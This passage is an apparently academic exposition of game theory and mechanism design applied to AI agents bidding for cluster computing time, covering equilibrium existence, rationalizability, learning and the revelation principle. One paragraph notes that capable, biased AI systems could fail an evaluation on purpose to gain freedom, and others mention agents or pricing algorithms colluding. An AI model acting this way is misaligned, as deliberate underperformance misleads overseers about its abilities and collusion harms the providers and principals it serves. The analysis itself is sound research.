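Auctions fail the continuity requirement because the smallest increase over a rival's bid can turn a loss into a win. Suppose fractional bids are possible, agent 1's value is 10 and agent 2 bids 4. Agent 1 wants to make the lowest bid above 4, but there isn't one. If ties went to the agent with the higher value, agent 1 could bid exactly 4. Jackson and Swinkels (1999) generalize this idea in *Existence of Equilibrium in Auctions and Discontinuous Bayesian Games*. They show that auctions and similar games may have no equilibrium under standard tie-breaking rules, but do have one if the rule can depend on private information, which the players are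 willing to reveal truthfully. In a large class of auctions where each bidder knows its own value, ties never occur in equilibrium.

Athey (2001) uses another method, which suits software. She restricts bids to a coarse grid, finds an equilibrium in which agents with higher types never choose lower actions, and then makes the grid progressively finer. A sequence of such plans always has a subsequence that converges, and the structure of auctions rules out jumps in the limit that would prevent it from being an equilibrium.

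Some infinite games have no usable equilibrium. According to Hellman and Levy, Robert Simon gave a three-player example in 2003 with no measurable equilibrium, meaning none regular enough for expected payoffs to be defined across the whole state space. In 2012 Ziv Hellman found a two-player game without even an approximate measurable equilibrium. The state space in these examples divides into uncountably many separate parts, and the players always have common knowledge of which part they are in. Each part has an equilibrium, but no measurable rule picks one from every part.

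Hellman and Levy characterise when this can happen, for types that consider only finitely or countably many states possible. A measurable equilibrium always exists if a countable list of events generates everything that can become common knowledge, and if no such list does, they can construct a game that has none. The same condition also rules out cases where players could not agree on a bet before learning their types but would all accept one afterwards. Programs store values and bids with a fixed number of digits, so a provider can always describe its auction as a finite game and avoid these problems.

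### The cost of finding one

A plan specifies an action for each type. An agent with two actions and ten types has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, and two such agents have 1,048,576 pairs of plans. If each agent instead chooses among ten bids, it has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, plans.

Checking a proposed equilibrium takes far less work than finding one. For two agents with two actions and ten types each, the check computes the expected payoff of both actions for every type against the rival's ten types, which takes 400 multiplications. But no known method finds an equilibrium of every finite game in time that grows only moderately with the size of the game. Repeatedly replacing each plan with a best reply, as we did to get from 6 to 8, can cycle in other games without reaching an equilibrium.

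Auctions are easier to solve if higher values never lead to lower bids. With ten types ordered by value, only 11 plans meet this condition when there are two possible bids, and with ten bids the number of plans falls from ten billion to 92,378. The provider can safely limit the search to these plans only if it has shown that best replies meet the condition. They do not when agent 1 may have a rerun, because its types then cannot be ranked by value alone.

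### Types that look the same and play differently

In an equilibrium, each type's beliefs determine which bids are best for it. Ely and Pęski (2006), in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, show with a small example that two types with the same belief hierarchy can have different interim rationalizable actions.

Each of two agents privately tosses a fair coin, and the result is its type. The state of nature is whether the coins match. Whether an agent sees heads or tails, it thinks a match has probability 1/2. It is also certain that the other agent thinks so, and so on at every order. All the types therefore have the same belief hierarchy. A simpler type space, in which each agent has only one type and believes the two states are equally likely, produces the same hierarchy.

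Each agent now chooses a, b or c. Action c always gives a payoff of 0. If neither agent chooses c, each gains 1 when their actions are the same and the coins match, or when their actions differ and the coins differ, and each loses 10 otherwise. An agent that chooses a or b while the other chooses c also loses 10.

With the coins, both agents can choose a on heads and b on tails. Their actions are then the same exactly when the coins match, so both always gain 1, and this is an equilibrium. In the simpler type space, any pair of choices from a and b gains 1 half the time and loses 10 the other half, for an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. Choosing a or b against c is even worse, so the only reasonable action is c.

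A coin gives its owner no information about the state, but the two agents can use their coins to make their combined actions depend on it. Similarly, a secret code can be split into two halves so that the message can be read only by combining them. A provider that gives each agent one half changes what the agents can achieve without changing any belief in their hierarchies. If the provider then models each agent with a single type, it will predict c but may observe a and b.

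Ely and Pęski identify the missing information. For each type, they ask what the agent would believe about the state if it learned the other's type. With the coins, it would become certain of a match or certain of a mismatch, with equal probability. In the simpler space, it would still say 1/2. They build a full hierarchy from these conditional beliefs. Two types have the same rationalizable actions in every two-player game exactly when these new hierarchies agree. (An action is rationalizable if it survives when we repeatedly delete actions that are not a best reply to anything that remains.)

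### Interim correlated rationalizability

Instead of enriching the hierarchy, we can choose a solution concept for which the ordinary hierarchy is enough. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, define one by rounds of deletion. At the start, every type may take every action. In each later round, a type keeps an action only if it is a best reply to some forecast, meaning a probability distribution over the other agent's type, the state and the other agent's action. The forecast must meet two conditions:

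- it gives positive probability only to actions that the other agent's types still have
- if we ignore the actions, it agrees with the type's own beliefs about the state and the other agent's type.

The actions that survive every round are interim correlated rationalizable. "Correlated" means that an agent's forecast may link the other agent's action to the state, even when that other agent's type is held fixed. In the simpler version of the coin game, agent 1 may forecast that agent 2 will choose a if the coins match and b if they don't. Action a is a best reply to this forecast because it would always gain 1. All three actions therefore survive in both type spaces, so the coins no longer make a difference.

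Dekel and colleagues prove in general that types with the same hierarchy have the same surviving actions, whichever type space they come from. The actions deleted in the first round depend only on first-order beliefs, because the forecast of the other agent's action is still unrestricted. The second round depends on beliefs about which of the other agent's actions were deleted in the first, and therefore on second-order beliefs. Each further round uses one more order. They also prove that the surviving actions are exactly those consistent with common certainty that everyone is rational and that the type space is correct.

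The concept assumes less than equilibrium does and often predicts less. In the slot auction with a highest permitted bid, it rules out bids above 4 for a low agent, and it rules out bidding 0 or more than 8 for a high agent. It allows all other bids. For example, a high agent may reasonably bid 1 if it expects a low rival to bid 0 and a high rival to bid 8. The provider's revenue on a given night could then be anything from 0 to 8.

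Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the concept permits behavior that seems irrational. Two agents may bet on an event to which both assign probability 0.5. Placing a bet costs 1, and if both bet, the loser also pays the winner 3. If both always bet, each loses 1 on average, yet betting is rationalizable. Agent 1 can believe that agent 2 will bet exactly when agent 1 is going to win, which makes agent 1's expected payoff from betting 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Agent 2 can believe the same about agent 1. The agents share a prior about the event, but the concept does not require them to share a prior about each other's actions. If a lone bettor lost 4 instead of 1, no type whose beliefs come from a common prior could justify betting.

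A stricter version, interim independent rationalizability, requires the forecast of another agent's action to depend only on that agent's type. This rules out the bets but brings back the difference between the coin game's two type spaces. Dekel and colleagues defend the permissive version by treating nature as another player. If agent 1 does not know why agent 2 would choose one reasonable action over another, it has no obvious basis for assuming that the reason is unrelated to the state. They also consider a compromise that allows players' actions to be correlated with each other but not with the state. Its answers are unstable, because adding an onlooker who knows the state but whose actions affect nobody makes the bets reasonable again.

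For a provider, rationalizability is the right test of a rule's safety, because a rule that works for every rationalizable action works no matter how well the agents predict each other. Estimating revenue requires the more precise prediction of an equilibrium, and a reason to think the agents will reach one.

The choice between equilibrium and rationalizability matters less in some games. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* studies large populations in which each agent gains more from a higher action when others choose higher actions. The highest and lowest rationalizable plans are then equilibria, so if the game has only one equilibrium, each agent has only one rationalizable action and both concepts make the same prediction. First-price auctions generally lack this structure, because a rival's higher bid can make it better for an agent to give up on winning and bid low.

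### Keeping only the beliefs that a game needs

Most of the information in a belief hierarchy makes no difference in a given game. In *Strategic Type Spaces*, Gossner and Veiel (2026) fix a finite game and keep only the distinctions that affect which actions survive each round of deletion. An agent's strategic type is the list of its surviving actions after each round. Gossner and Veiel prove that these lists form the smallest description from which one can still compute every round.

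Suppose two agents must each choose between a new and an old file format for exchanging data. If the new format works, both gain 1 when they choose the same format and nothing otherwise. If it has a bug, the old format is better for each agent whatever the other does. In the first round, an agent drops the new format if it thinks a bug is more likely than not. In later rounds, it drops the new format if the probability of a bug, plus the probability that the format works but the other agent has already dropped it, exceeds 1/2.

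An agent's strategic type is therefore just the round in which it drops the new format, or "never". Higher-order beliefs can still matter. An agent that is certain the format works, but also certain that the other agent is certain of a bug, drops the format in round two. An agent that is certain it faces this type drops it in round three.

Gossner and Veiel show that for every finite game, a finite automaton generates the strategic types. An automaton is a diagram with finitely many positions and arrows between them, and each path through it gives one list. Here it needs only two positions, "both formats" and "old format only". An agent may stay at the first or move to the second, but cannot move back. If a bug made the old format best for agent 1 but the new one best for agent 2, the diagram would have four positions, because agent 1 could settle on the old format only in odd rounds and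 on the new one only in even rounds. The number of positions is finite because the set of surviving actions can only shrink. With m actions, this set changes at most m − 1 times. The waits between changes can be arbitrarily long, but they have only finitely many different effects on what can follow.

This helps a designer who wants to ask agents about their higher-order beliefs, because it shows which answers could affect behaviour. But the description applies to only one game, so a provider that changes the auction rules needs a new one. The result also covers only interim correlated rationalizability. Equilibrium can depend on devices like the private coins, which the lists do not record. Gossner and Veiel leave open whether a finite description exists for the independent version, and their automaton relies on finite sets of states and actions.

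### Whether agents learn to play an equilibrium

An equilibrium requires each agent to forecast the other's plan correctly, but the definition does not specify how the agents come to do so. They may learn from experience, for example by meeting in the same auction every night and seeing each other's bids.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews the main results on this kind of learning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with a prior over each other's strategies for the whole repeated game, update it by Bayes' rule and always choose a best reply. Their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that no player gives probability zero to something that can actually happen.

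The condition is easy to violate. Suppose each agent is certain that the other bids the same amount on every high night, but is unsure what that amount is. Each then adjusts its own bid as it learns, so neither bid is constant. When a rival that has been bidding 7 switches to 8, the agent observes an event to which it had assigned probability zero, and Bayes' rule does not define its updated beliefs.

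Widening the prior may not solve the problem. If an agent can learn more strategies, its own best reply may become too complicated for the other agent to learn. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that players often cannot both learn and choose best replies after every possible history. Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that this requirement is stronger than necessary, because players only need accurate forecasts along the actual path of play. The impossibility still holds for one class of games.

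Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein offered a different solution in 2016, for agents that reason about each other as programs. They wanted a set of strategies that includes the best replies to priors over that same set. Ordinary programs run into a paradox, since a program that could predict its rival exactly could also do the opposite of what the rival predicted. They gave every program access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about what other programs with the same device will do, and answers at random in borderline cases. With the oracle, the set contains every computable strategy and the best replies to priors over the set. Agents that always choose the best reply can still fail to learn, because they may never try the actions that would correct their beliefs. Agents that draw one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, and act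 as if it were true, come arbitrarily close to equilibrium. The result shows that the problem can be solved in principle, since no real computer contains such an oracle, although programs can approximate it.

Kang applies similar reasoning to language models. He cites evidence that they do not reliably maximise expected payoffs, and instead models them as drawing one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy and replying to it. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss from this shortcut is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If an agent gives one hypothesis probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The loss shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure of the right hypothesis, or of one that calls for the same reply.

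Kang proves that such agents eventually play in a way that is close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. One might object that each agent is trying to learn a moving target, because its opponent is learning too. Kang's answer is that an opponent's strategy includes how it responds to every history, so it stays fixed even while the opponent's actions change. The proof relies on these assumptions:

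- **The kind of game.** The game must lie outside the class that Norman's result leaves unsolved. This excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which a player that commits to one action does worse than it could by randomising.
- **The grain of truth.** No agent rules out anything that can happen in the actual play.
- **A short list of hypotheses.** Each agent considers finitely many strategies for its opponent, the true one is on the list, and experience eventually eliminates those that would call for a different reply.

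The last assumption is the most demanding. In Kang's experiments, Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played five repeated games against copies of itself, and Kang reports that the results agreed with the theory. But the model chose its hypothesis from a prepared list, and the procedure then simulated candidate replies and picked the best. Kang designed the list so that a wrong hypothesis would eventually predict an action the opponent did not take. The experiments therefore support the procedure as a whole, but they provide little evidence about a model that has only a prompt and must think of the possible strategies itself. Kang notes that ordinary models often fail to reach equilibrium when simply asked to play.

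The theorem does not directly cover the slot auction. In Kang's basic model the payoffs are common knowledge, and in an extension each agent learns its own payoffs from what it receives after acting. In the auction, an agent learns what the hour is worth before it bids, and that value changes nightly.

Even if the agents reached an equilibrium, it might be bad for the provider. A repeated game usually has many more equilibria than a single round. Two agents that meet every night could both keep their bids well below 8, if each expected the other to bid aggressively after any attempt to win more often. Kang cites earlier work in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating.

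## Designing a mechanism in which truthful reports are an equilibrium

Once the provider has fixed its rules, it can calculate the bids, but it cannot do this for every set of rules it might choose. It could hold one round of bidding or ten, let the agents bargain with each other, or ask for some new kind of message. The revelation principle removes most of the search through these possibilities. If the agents reach an outcome in an equilibrium of some mechanism, they can also reach it in an equilibrium of a direct mechanism, where the designer asks each agent for its type and every agent reports truthfully.

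### The revelation principle

In one equilibrium of the slot auction, a high agent bids 8 and a low agent bids 3. Suppose the provider replaces the auction with a form that has two boxes, "high" and "low", and promises to enter a bid of 8 for any agent that ticks "high" and 3 for any that ticks "low". Ticking the wrong box has the same effect as making the other type's bid in the old auction, and neither type could gain by doing that. If the firms' jobs match on 80 per cent of nights and the rival is honest, a high agent expects 1.2 from ticking "high" and 0.7 from ticking "low". A low agent expects a gain of 0.4 from ticking "low" and a loss of 3.6 from ticking "high". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the hour goes to the same firm at the same price as before.

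The general proof follows the same steps. Write g for the function that turns the agents' messages into an outcome. Let s₁ and s₂ be equilibrium strategies, so that s₁(t₁) is the message that type t₁ of agent 1 sends. Define a direct mechanism f by

f(t₁, t₂) = g(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂)).

In the original mechanism, type t₁ cannot gain by sending a different message m:

E[u₁(g(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂))) | t₁] ≥ E[u₁(g(m, s₂(t₂))) | t₁].

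Here E[… | t₁] is an average over type t₁'s beliefs, and u₁ is the payoff to an agent whose true type is t₁. The inequality holds for every message, including s₁(t₁′), the one that some other type t₁′ would have sent. Putting that message in place of m gives

E[u₁(f(t₁, t₂)) | t₁] ≥ E[u₁(f(t₁′, t₂)) | t₁],

so type t₁ does at least as well by reporting t₁ as by reporting t₁′. The same argument works for agent 2 and for any number of agents. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare run the argument in reverse: a type with a profitable lie in the direct mechanism would also have had a profitable deviation in the original one.

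Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), and several researchers later extended it independently to Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Roger Myerson then developed it furthest. Novikov matches it with the "fair play principle", which V. N. Burkov formulated in the Soviet Union in 1969. A designer uses direct mechanisms to find the best achievable outcome, then looks for more natural rules that a real institution could use to produce it.

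### What the principle does not promise

The two-box form has an honest equilibrium, but it also has one in which both agents always tick "low". A high agent whose rival always ticks "low" gains 3.5 on average by doing the same, because it wins half the time at a price of 3. Ticking "high" would gain it only 2. In this second equilibrium the provider earns 3 a night, and a coin toss in effect decides who gets the hour. The original auction has no such equilibrium, since a high agent facing a bid of 3 would bid 4 and win outright. The provider introduced it by limiting the agents to two messages. Both agents do better in it than in the honest equilibrium, whatever their types, so two bidders that meet every night might well find it.

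Novikov distinguishes full implementation, where every equilibrium gives a desired outcome, from partial implementation, where at least one does. The revelation principle concerns partial implementation. Burkov's school measured a mechanism by both its best and worst equilibrium, and in the incentive problems that Novikov surveys, arbitrarily small bonuses are enough to guarantee the best equilibrium's outcome. A small bonus would not help the provider, because a high agent whose rival always ticks "low" gains 1.5 by ticking the wrong box.

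A type can also be too long to report. It includes an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, which an agent can report briefly only if the designer has fixed a short list of types in advance. Even the values alone can be too many to report. An agent that might want any combination of 30 different hours has over a billion of them. A mechanism with short messages, such as bids on single hours, may then be the only practical one, although the revelation principle still helps the designer work out the best that such a mechanism could achieve.

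Finally, the proof assumes that the designer follows the announced rules. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest report, a provider that sees reports of 10 and 4 should charge 4, but it could invent a third bidder at 9 and charge 9. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a 2020 result by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li that many standard mechanisms stop working when a rational auctioneer can exploit what it learns, unless something further binds the auctioneer. An agent that expects such manipulation will not report truthfully.

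### Incentive and participation constraints

The last inequality in the proof defines a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism: for each type, truth is best on average over that type's beliefs, provided that the others are truthful. *Preliminary notes on auction design* simplifies it for auctions with independent values. Let Q(v) be the probability that an agent reporting v wins, averaged over the other agents' values, and let P(v) be its average payment. The condition is then

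vQ(v) − P(v) ≥ vQ(z) − P(z)

for every true value v and every false report z.

A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. In lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2025), the inequality must hold for every possible list of bids, not just on average. The two-box form fails this stricter test because a high agent that knew its rival had ticked "low" would gain 2 by telling the truth but an average of 3.5 by lying.

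Truthful reports are an equilibrium in a second-price auction, because an agent's report affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins. Suppose the other report is 7. An agent with a value of 10 gains 3 with any report above 7. An agent with a value of 4 would lose 3 by winning, and its true report avoids this. Neither agent needs a belief about its rival, which is a considerable advantage when nobody knows whether the bidding software has sensible beliefs.

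A participation constraint requires each agent to do at least as well as it would by staying out. It can apply ex ante, at the interim stage or ex post, and it is stricter the later the agent can leave. The Edinburgh notes use the ex post version, under which a truthful bidder never ends up worse off than if it had stayed out, whatever the others bid. In the slot example, a fixed fee of 3 for answering "urgent" satisfies the interim constraint but violates the ex post one, because an agent with an urgent job may lose the coin toss and pay 3 without getting the slot. A firm that forbids its agent to pay without getting the slot would have to keep it out of this mechanism.

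With two agents and two types each, Bayesian incentive compatibility requires four inequalities and interim participation requires four more. All eight are linear in the winning probabilities and payments, so the provider can find its best direct mechanism by linear programming.

### The payments that go with an allocation

Suppose now that an agent's value can be any number from 0 to 1 and that values are independent. Write U(v) = vQ(v) − P(v) for the payoff that an honest agent with value v expects. If this agent reports z, it expects U(z) + (v − z)Q(z), because it wins as often and pays as much as an honest agent with value z but values the hour at v − z more. Honesty must be at least as good as this, and the same must hold with v and z exchanged. For v greater than z, the two conditions together give

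(v − z)Q(z) ≤ U(v) − U(z) ≤ (v − z)Q(v).

So Q(v) cannot be less than Q(z), which means that a higher report must never lower an agent's chance of winning. A rule that gives the hour to the second-highest bidder violates this condition, and no payments can make it truthful. Letting z approach v also shows that U rises at the rate Q(v). Adding up these increases from 0 to v and solving for the payment gives

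P(v) = vQ(v) − ∫₀ᵛ Q(z) dz − U(0).

Conversely, these payments make truthful reporting an equilibrium for any allocation rule in which a higher report never lowers the chance of winning. Myerson derived the formula in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). Once the designer has chosen who wins, the only remaining choice that affects average payments is the constant U(0).

Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. As an agent's report rises, its probability of winning increases, either in steps or smoothly. For each increase, the agent pays the size of the increase times the report at which it occurs. If the highest report wins and the rival reports 0.6, the agent's probability of winning jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.6, so if it wins it pays 0.6, as under the second-price rule.

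The formula also explains why two different auctions can earn the same revenue on average. If two agents have values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the hour goes to the agent with the higher value, an agent with value v wins with probability v and, by the formula, pays v²/2 on average. This holds in both the first-price auction, where the agent bids v/2 and pays that if it wins, and the second-price auction, where it pays v/2 on average when it wins. The provider earns 1/3 on average in both.

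To earn more, the provider has to change who wins. If U(0) = 0, averaging the payment formula over all values gives an expected revenue per agent of

∫₀¹ (2v − 1)Q(v) dv.

The term 2v − 1, or v − (1 − v), is called the virtual value. The subtracted 1 − v reflects the extra payoff that the provider must leave to agents with higher values when it sells to an agent with value v. The virtual value is negative when v is below 1/2, so the provider maximizes revenue by refusing all bids under 1/2. This raises its revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, but the hour stays unused on a quarter of nights even though both firms want it. A provider that cares about urgent jobs should therefore choose a different rule from one that cares about revenue.

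When only a few values are possible, the formula becomes a range. If values of 10 and 4 are equally likely and ties are split evenly, a high agent wins with probability 3/4 and a low agent with probability 1/4. The inequalities require a high agent's expected payoff to be between 1.5 and 4.5 more than a low agent's.

### Balancing the budget

Suppose the two firms lease the cluster jointly. They want each hour to go to the firm that needs it more, and they don't want to pay an outsider. In a second-price auction, someone would have to receive the winner's payment. If the loser received it, the loser would have a reason to overstate how much it values the hour to raise the price.

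Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet solved this problem in 1979 with the expected-externality mechanism. Each agent receives the value that the other agent can expect from the hour, given the first agent's report and assuming that the other is honest. If agent 1 reports high, agent 2 gets the hour only when it is also high and wins the toss, so its expected value is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If agent 1 reports low, agent 2 expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Agent 1 therefore receives 2.5 for reporting high and 6 for reporting low. Before subtracting what it pays, agent 1 expects the following:

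| True value | Report | Expected value of the hour | Amount received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | high | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | low | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 4 | low | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | high | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Each total is the sum of what both firms can expect from the hour. The rules are designed to maximize this sum, and the agent wants the same thing, so it does best to report truthfully.

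To balance the budget, each agent pays the amount the other receives. This payment averages 4.25 and does not depend on the payer's own report, so it leaves the incentives unchanged. After paying, a high agent still expects 5.75 and a low agent 2.75, so both take part.

In this small example, truth is a dominant strategy because reporting high always costs 3.5, like the earlier fixed fee for answering "urgent". This no longer holds with more possible values. Suppose a value of 7 is also possible and all three values are equally likely. An agent then receives 1.67 for reporting 10, 4.5 for reporting 7 and 6.33 for reporting 4. Honesty is still best on average, but an agent with a value of 10 that was sure its rival's value was 4 would report 7, because it would still win and would receive 4.5 instead of 1.67. In general, the mechanism therefore depends on the agents having the beliefs that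 the designer used to calculate the amounts. The argument also assumes independent types, because otherwise an agent's expectation about the other would vary with its own type.

### One buyer and one seller

If agent 2's firm already owned the hour and had an urgent job, it would refuse this mechanism, because it would gain 10 by using the hour itself and only 5.75 by taking part. When there are only two possible values, a posted price of 7 is a simple remedy, since a low-value owner sells to a high-value buyer and nobody else wants to trade. No such remedy exists when the possible values fill a continuous range.

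Suppose that a buyer's value v and a seller's cost c are independent, that each can take any value in its own interval, and that the two intervals overlap. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can then satisfy Bayesian incentive compatibility and interim participation and also produce trade whenever v exceeds c, without outside money.

The payment formula gives a short proof when v and c are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Trading whenever v exceeds c creates an average gain of 1/6. A buyer with value v then trades with probability v, so its expected payoff must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller's payoff must also average at least 1/6. Truthful reporting therefore requires the two agents' average payoffs to total at least 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6.

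A designer can lower these payoffs by allowing fewer trades. Suppose trade happens only if v exceeds c by at least k. The average gain from trade is then (1 − k)²(1 + 2k)/6, and the two payoffs together must average at least (1 − k)³/3. The smallest k at which the gain covers the payoffs is 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other kind of rule does better, so the best mechanism yields an average gain of 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. It blocks the 44 per cent of mutually beneficial trades that have the smallest gains.

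One procedure that can achieve this result has the buyer and seller each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v names 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c names 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade exactly when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.5, the buyer offers about 0.48 and the seller asks for about 0.58, so they don't trade even though both could gain.

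*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with people more often than an agent trained to imitate people. Such failures may be a defect of training. But when both sides have private information and look after their own principals, some failures are unavoidable, however well both agents reason. An evaluator of AI negotiators that counts every missed deal as a mistake will therefore reward agents for giving away their principals' money to reach agreement.

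Relaxing one of the theorem's conditions can restore efficient trade. An outside subsidy would have to average 1/6, which equals the average gains from trade. A more promising option is for the principals to commit before their agents know what a particular deal is worth, because the expected-externality mechanism then works with a suitable fixed payment between the two sides. For example, a marketplace could ask firms to accept its rules for a year of trades, but it would have to stop agents from leaving when a particular trade looked bad for them.

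### Agents that act after they report

In the mechanisms so far, the agents only supply information, and the mechanism determines the outcome. But an AI agent that has won computing time also decides how to use it. The designer then needs both honesty in the report and obedience afterwards, meaning that the agent has an incentive to take the action the mechanism recommends.

It is not enough to check honesty and obedience separately. Suppose only one firm wants the hour. An urgent job is worth 10 on the whole cluster and 5 on half of it. A routine job fits on half the cluster and is worth 4 either way. The provider charges 5 for reporting "urgent" and recommends using the whole cluster. It charges 1 for reporting "routine" and recommends using half. An agent with an urgent job then faces four choices:

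| | Follows the recommendation | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports "urgent"** | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| **Reports "routine"** | 5 − 1 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The agent gains nothing by only lying or only disobeying, but it does best by doing both: reporting "routine" and then using the whole cluster. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation, and their definition of incentive compatibility compares honest and obedient behaviour with every combination of a false report and a later choice of action. The provider can prevent this double deviation by locking half of the machines after a "routine" report, which their model represents as a reward of minus infinity for the forbidden action.

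Their direct mechanism for several agents works in four steps:

1. Each agent reports a type that it is able to pass for.
2. The mechanism draws a plan for each agent and shows each agent only its own. A plan names an action for every private signal that the agent might receive.
3. Each agent receives its signal.
4. The agents choose their actions, and their rewards depend on all the reports, all the actions and the state of nature.

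Bergemann and colleagues prove that any outcome of a pure-strategy equilibrium in any mechanism with one round of communication is also the outcome of honest and obedient behaviour in a direct mechanism of this form. As before, the direct mechanism sends the messages that the reported types would have sent. It cannot act for the agents, because their signals arrive later, so it gives each agent a complete plan for responding to those signals. It draws the plans jointly to preserve any correlation among the original mechanism's private replies.

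Suppose an agent lies about its type and then acts as it likes. In the original mechanism, it could have sent the message of the type it claims to be and then taken the same action. That deviation would not have benefited the agent, so this one does not either. This step assumes that an agent that can pass for another type can also send every message available to that type. The proof does not need a common prior. The result again concerns partial implementation. Bergemann and colleagues leave the harder problem of ruling out bad equilibria, including ones in which the agents collude, to later work.

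For a single agent, they also extend the requirement that higher reports must not lower the chance of winning. In the slot auction, that requirement is the same as

10Q(10) + 4Q(4) ≥ 10Q(4) + 4Q(10),

so the two types together must value their own treatment at least as much as they would value a swap. The general condition considers any circle of types in which each can pass for the next, with a similar condition for the signals that arrive after the report. If a strong agent can pass for a weak one but not the reverse, those two types form no circle. The designer can then pay the strong agent enough to admit its strength without attracting false claims from weak ones.

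This remedy requires rewards that can be as large as necessary. In one of their examples, the designer can choose only which actions to permit after an evaluation, and the AI's preferred action may differ from the human's by some bias. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer does as well as if it knew the system's type, because a capable system earns more freedom by showing what it can do. If more capable systems are more biased, the best policy gives every system the same permissions, because any policy that restricted the capable systems more would lead them to fail the evaluation on purpose.

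### Types that change over time

A firm that rents computing time every night has a value that changes, and what its agent reports tonight may affect the terms it gets tomorrow. Tian proves a revelation principle for this case. A deviation can now consist of a false report tonight, a disobedient action that changes tomorrow's situation, and further lies later on. The designer does not have to check all such sequences. With a finite number of nights, or if payoffs in the distant future matter little enough, it can check one night at a time under three conditions:

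- **Obedience.** After a true report, the recommended action is best for the agent, counting both tonight's reward and the effect on later nights.
- **Honesty.** No false report does better, even if the agent follows it with the best action for its true type.
- **Promise consistency.** The future payoff used in these comparisons is the one that the mechanism actually delivers.

With several agents, reporting tonight's value may not be enough. If an agent's behaviour in the original mechanism depended on what it had seen on earlier nights, Tian requires the agent to report that private history too. Reports that were already long may therefore grow every night.

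The virtual value also changes over time. In the one-night auction it was v minus a deduction of 1 − v. On later nights, when payoffs are proportional to type, Tian multiplies this deduction by the effect of the first night's value on the current one. Suppose half of any difference in value carries over to the next night, and an agent's first value was 0.6. The deduction is 0.4 on the first night, 0.2 on the second and 0.1 on the third. The agent's initial private information becomes less predictive of its later needs, so the designer can gradually move towards the efficient allocation. Hidden actions can disturb this pattern, because the incentives needed for obedience may run out on any night.

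Limits on lying affect the payments too. If agents can understate their type but cannot overstate it, only one of the two inequalities behind Myerson's formula remains. An agent's payoff must then rise with its type at least as fast as the formula requires. Tian calls any excess a verification rent.

### Several designers at once

When two companies each write rules for their own agent and the agents affect each other, whether an agent is honest with its own company can depend on the other company's rules. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson 2026) works through a 1982 example in which Myerson showed that there may be no equilibrium among such companies.

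Each agent has a job of kind A or B, with equal probability, and reports it to its own company. The company then chooses action A, B or C. It earns 6 if the action matches the job, 5 from the safe action C, and nothing from a mismatch. An agent gains 1 from a match and nothing from C. From a mismatch it gains either 1 or 2, depending on the other company:

| | The other company chooses A or B | The other company chooses C |
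|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's gain from a mismatch** | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 2's gain from a mismatch** | 1 | 2 |

If company 2 always chooses C, agent 1 has nothing to gain by lying, so company 1 matches its action to the report. Agent 2 then has nothing to gain by lying either, so company 2 starts matching too. This gives agent 1 a reason to lie, so company 1 switches to C. Agent 2 now has a reason to lie, so company 2 returns to C and the cycle starts again. Agent 1 will lie if there is even a tiny probability that company 2 will choose A or B.

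Roberson restores an equilibrium by allowing small gains from lying. Each company picks its best mechanism among those in which its agent expects to gain at most ε by deviating. With ε = 0.05, in one equilibrium company 1 matches half of the time, company 2 matches a tenth of the time, and both choose C otherwise. Each agent could gain exactly 0.05 by lying. Roberson proves that such an equilibrium exists for every positive ε under broad conditions, and that an exact equilibrium exists in a class of contests between one-agent teams.

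The tolerance is reasonable if actual agents ignore small gains, which experiments can measure. The equilibrium is also missing only under the assumption that a company that changes its rules can count on its agent to respond in the way the company likes best. Roberson cites a 2023 paper in which Andrea Attar, Eloisa Campioni and Gwenaël Piaser find an equilibrium in Myerson's example without this assumption. A company that tests its mechanism while the other company's rules stay fixed would not discover that the equilibrium is missing.

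### Agents that can prove their types or show their code

Incentive constraints exist because agents can lie. If agents could prove their types, the designer might not need to pay them to be honest. Under suitable conditions, the ability to prove their types is enough to make all agents reveal them fully. An agent with a strong job shows its records, and observers assume that any agent withholding its records has a weaker job. The strongest of the remaining agents then also gains by showing its records.

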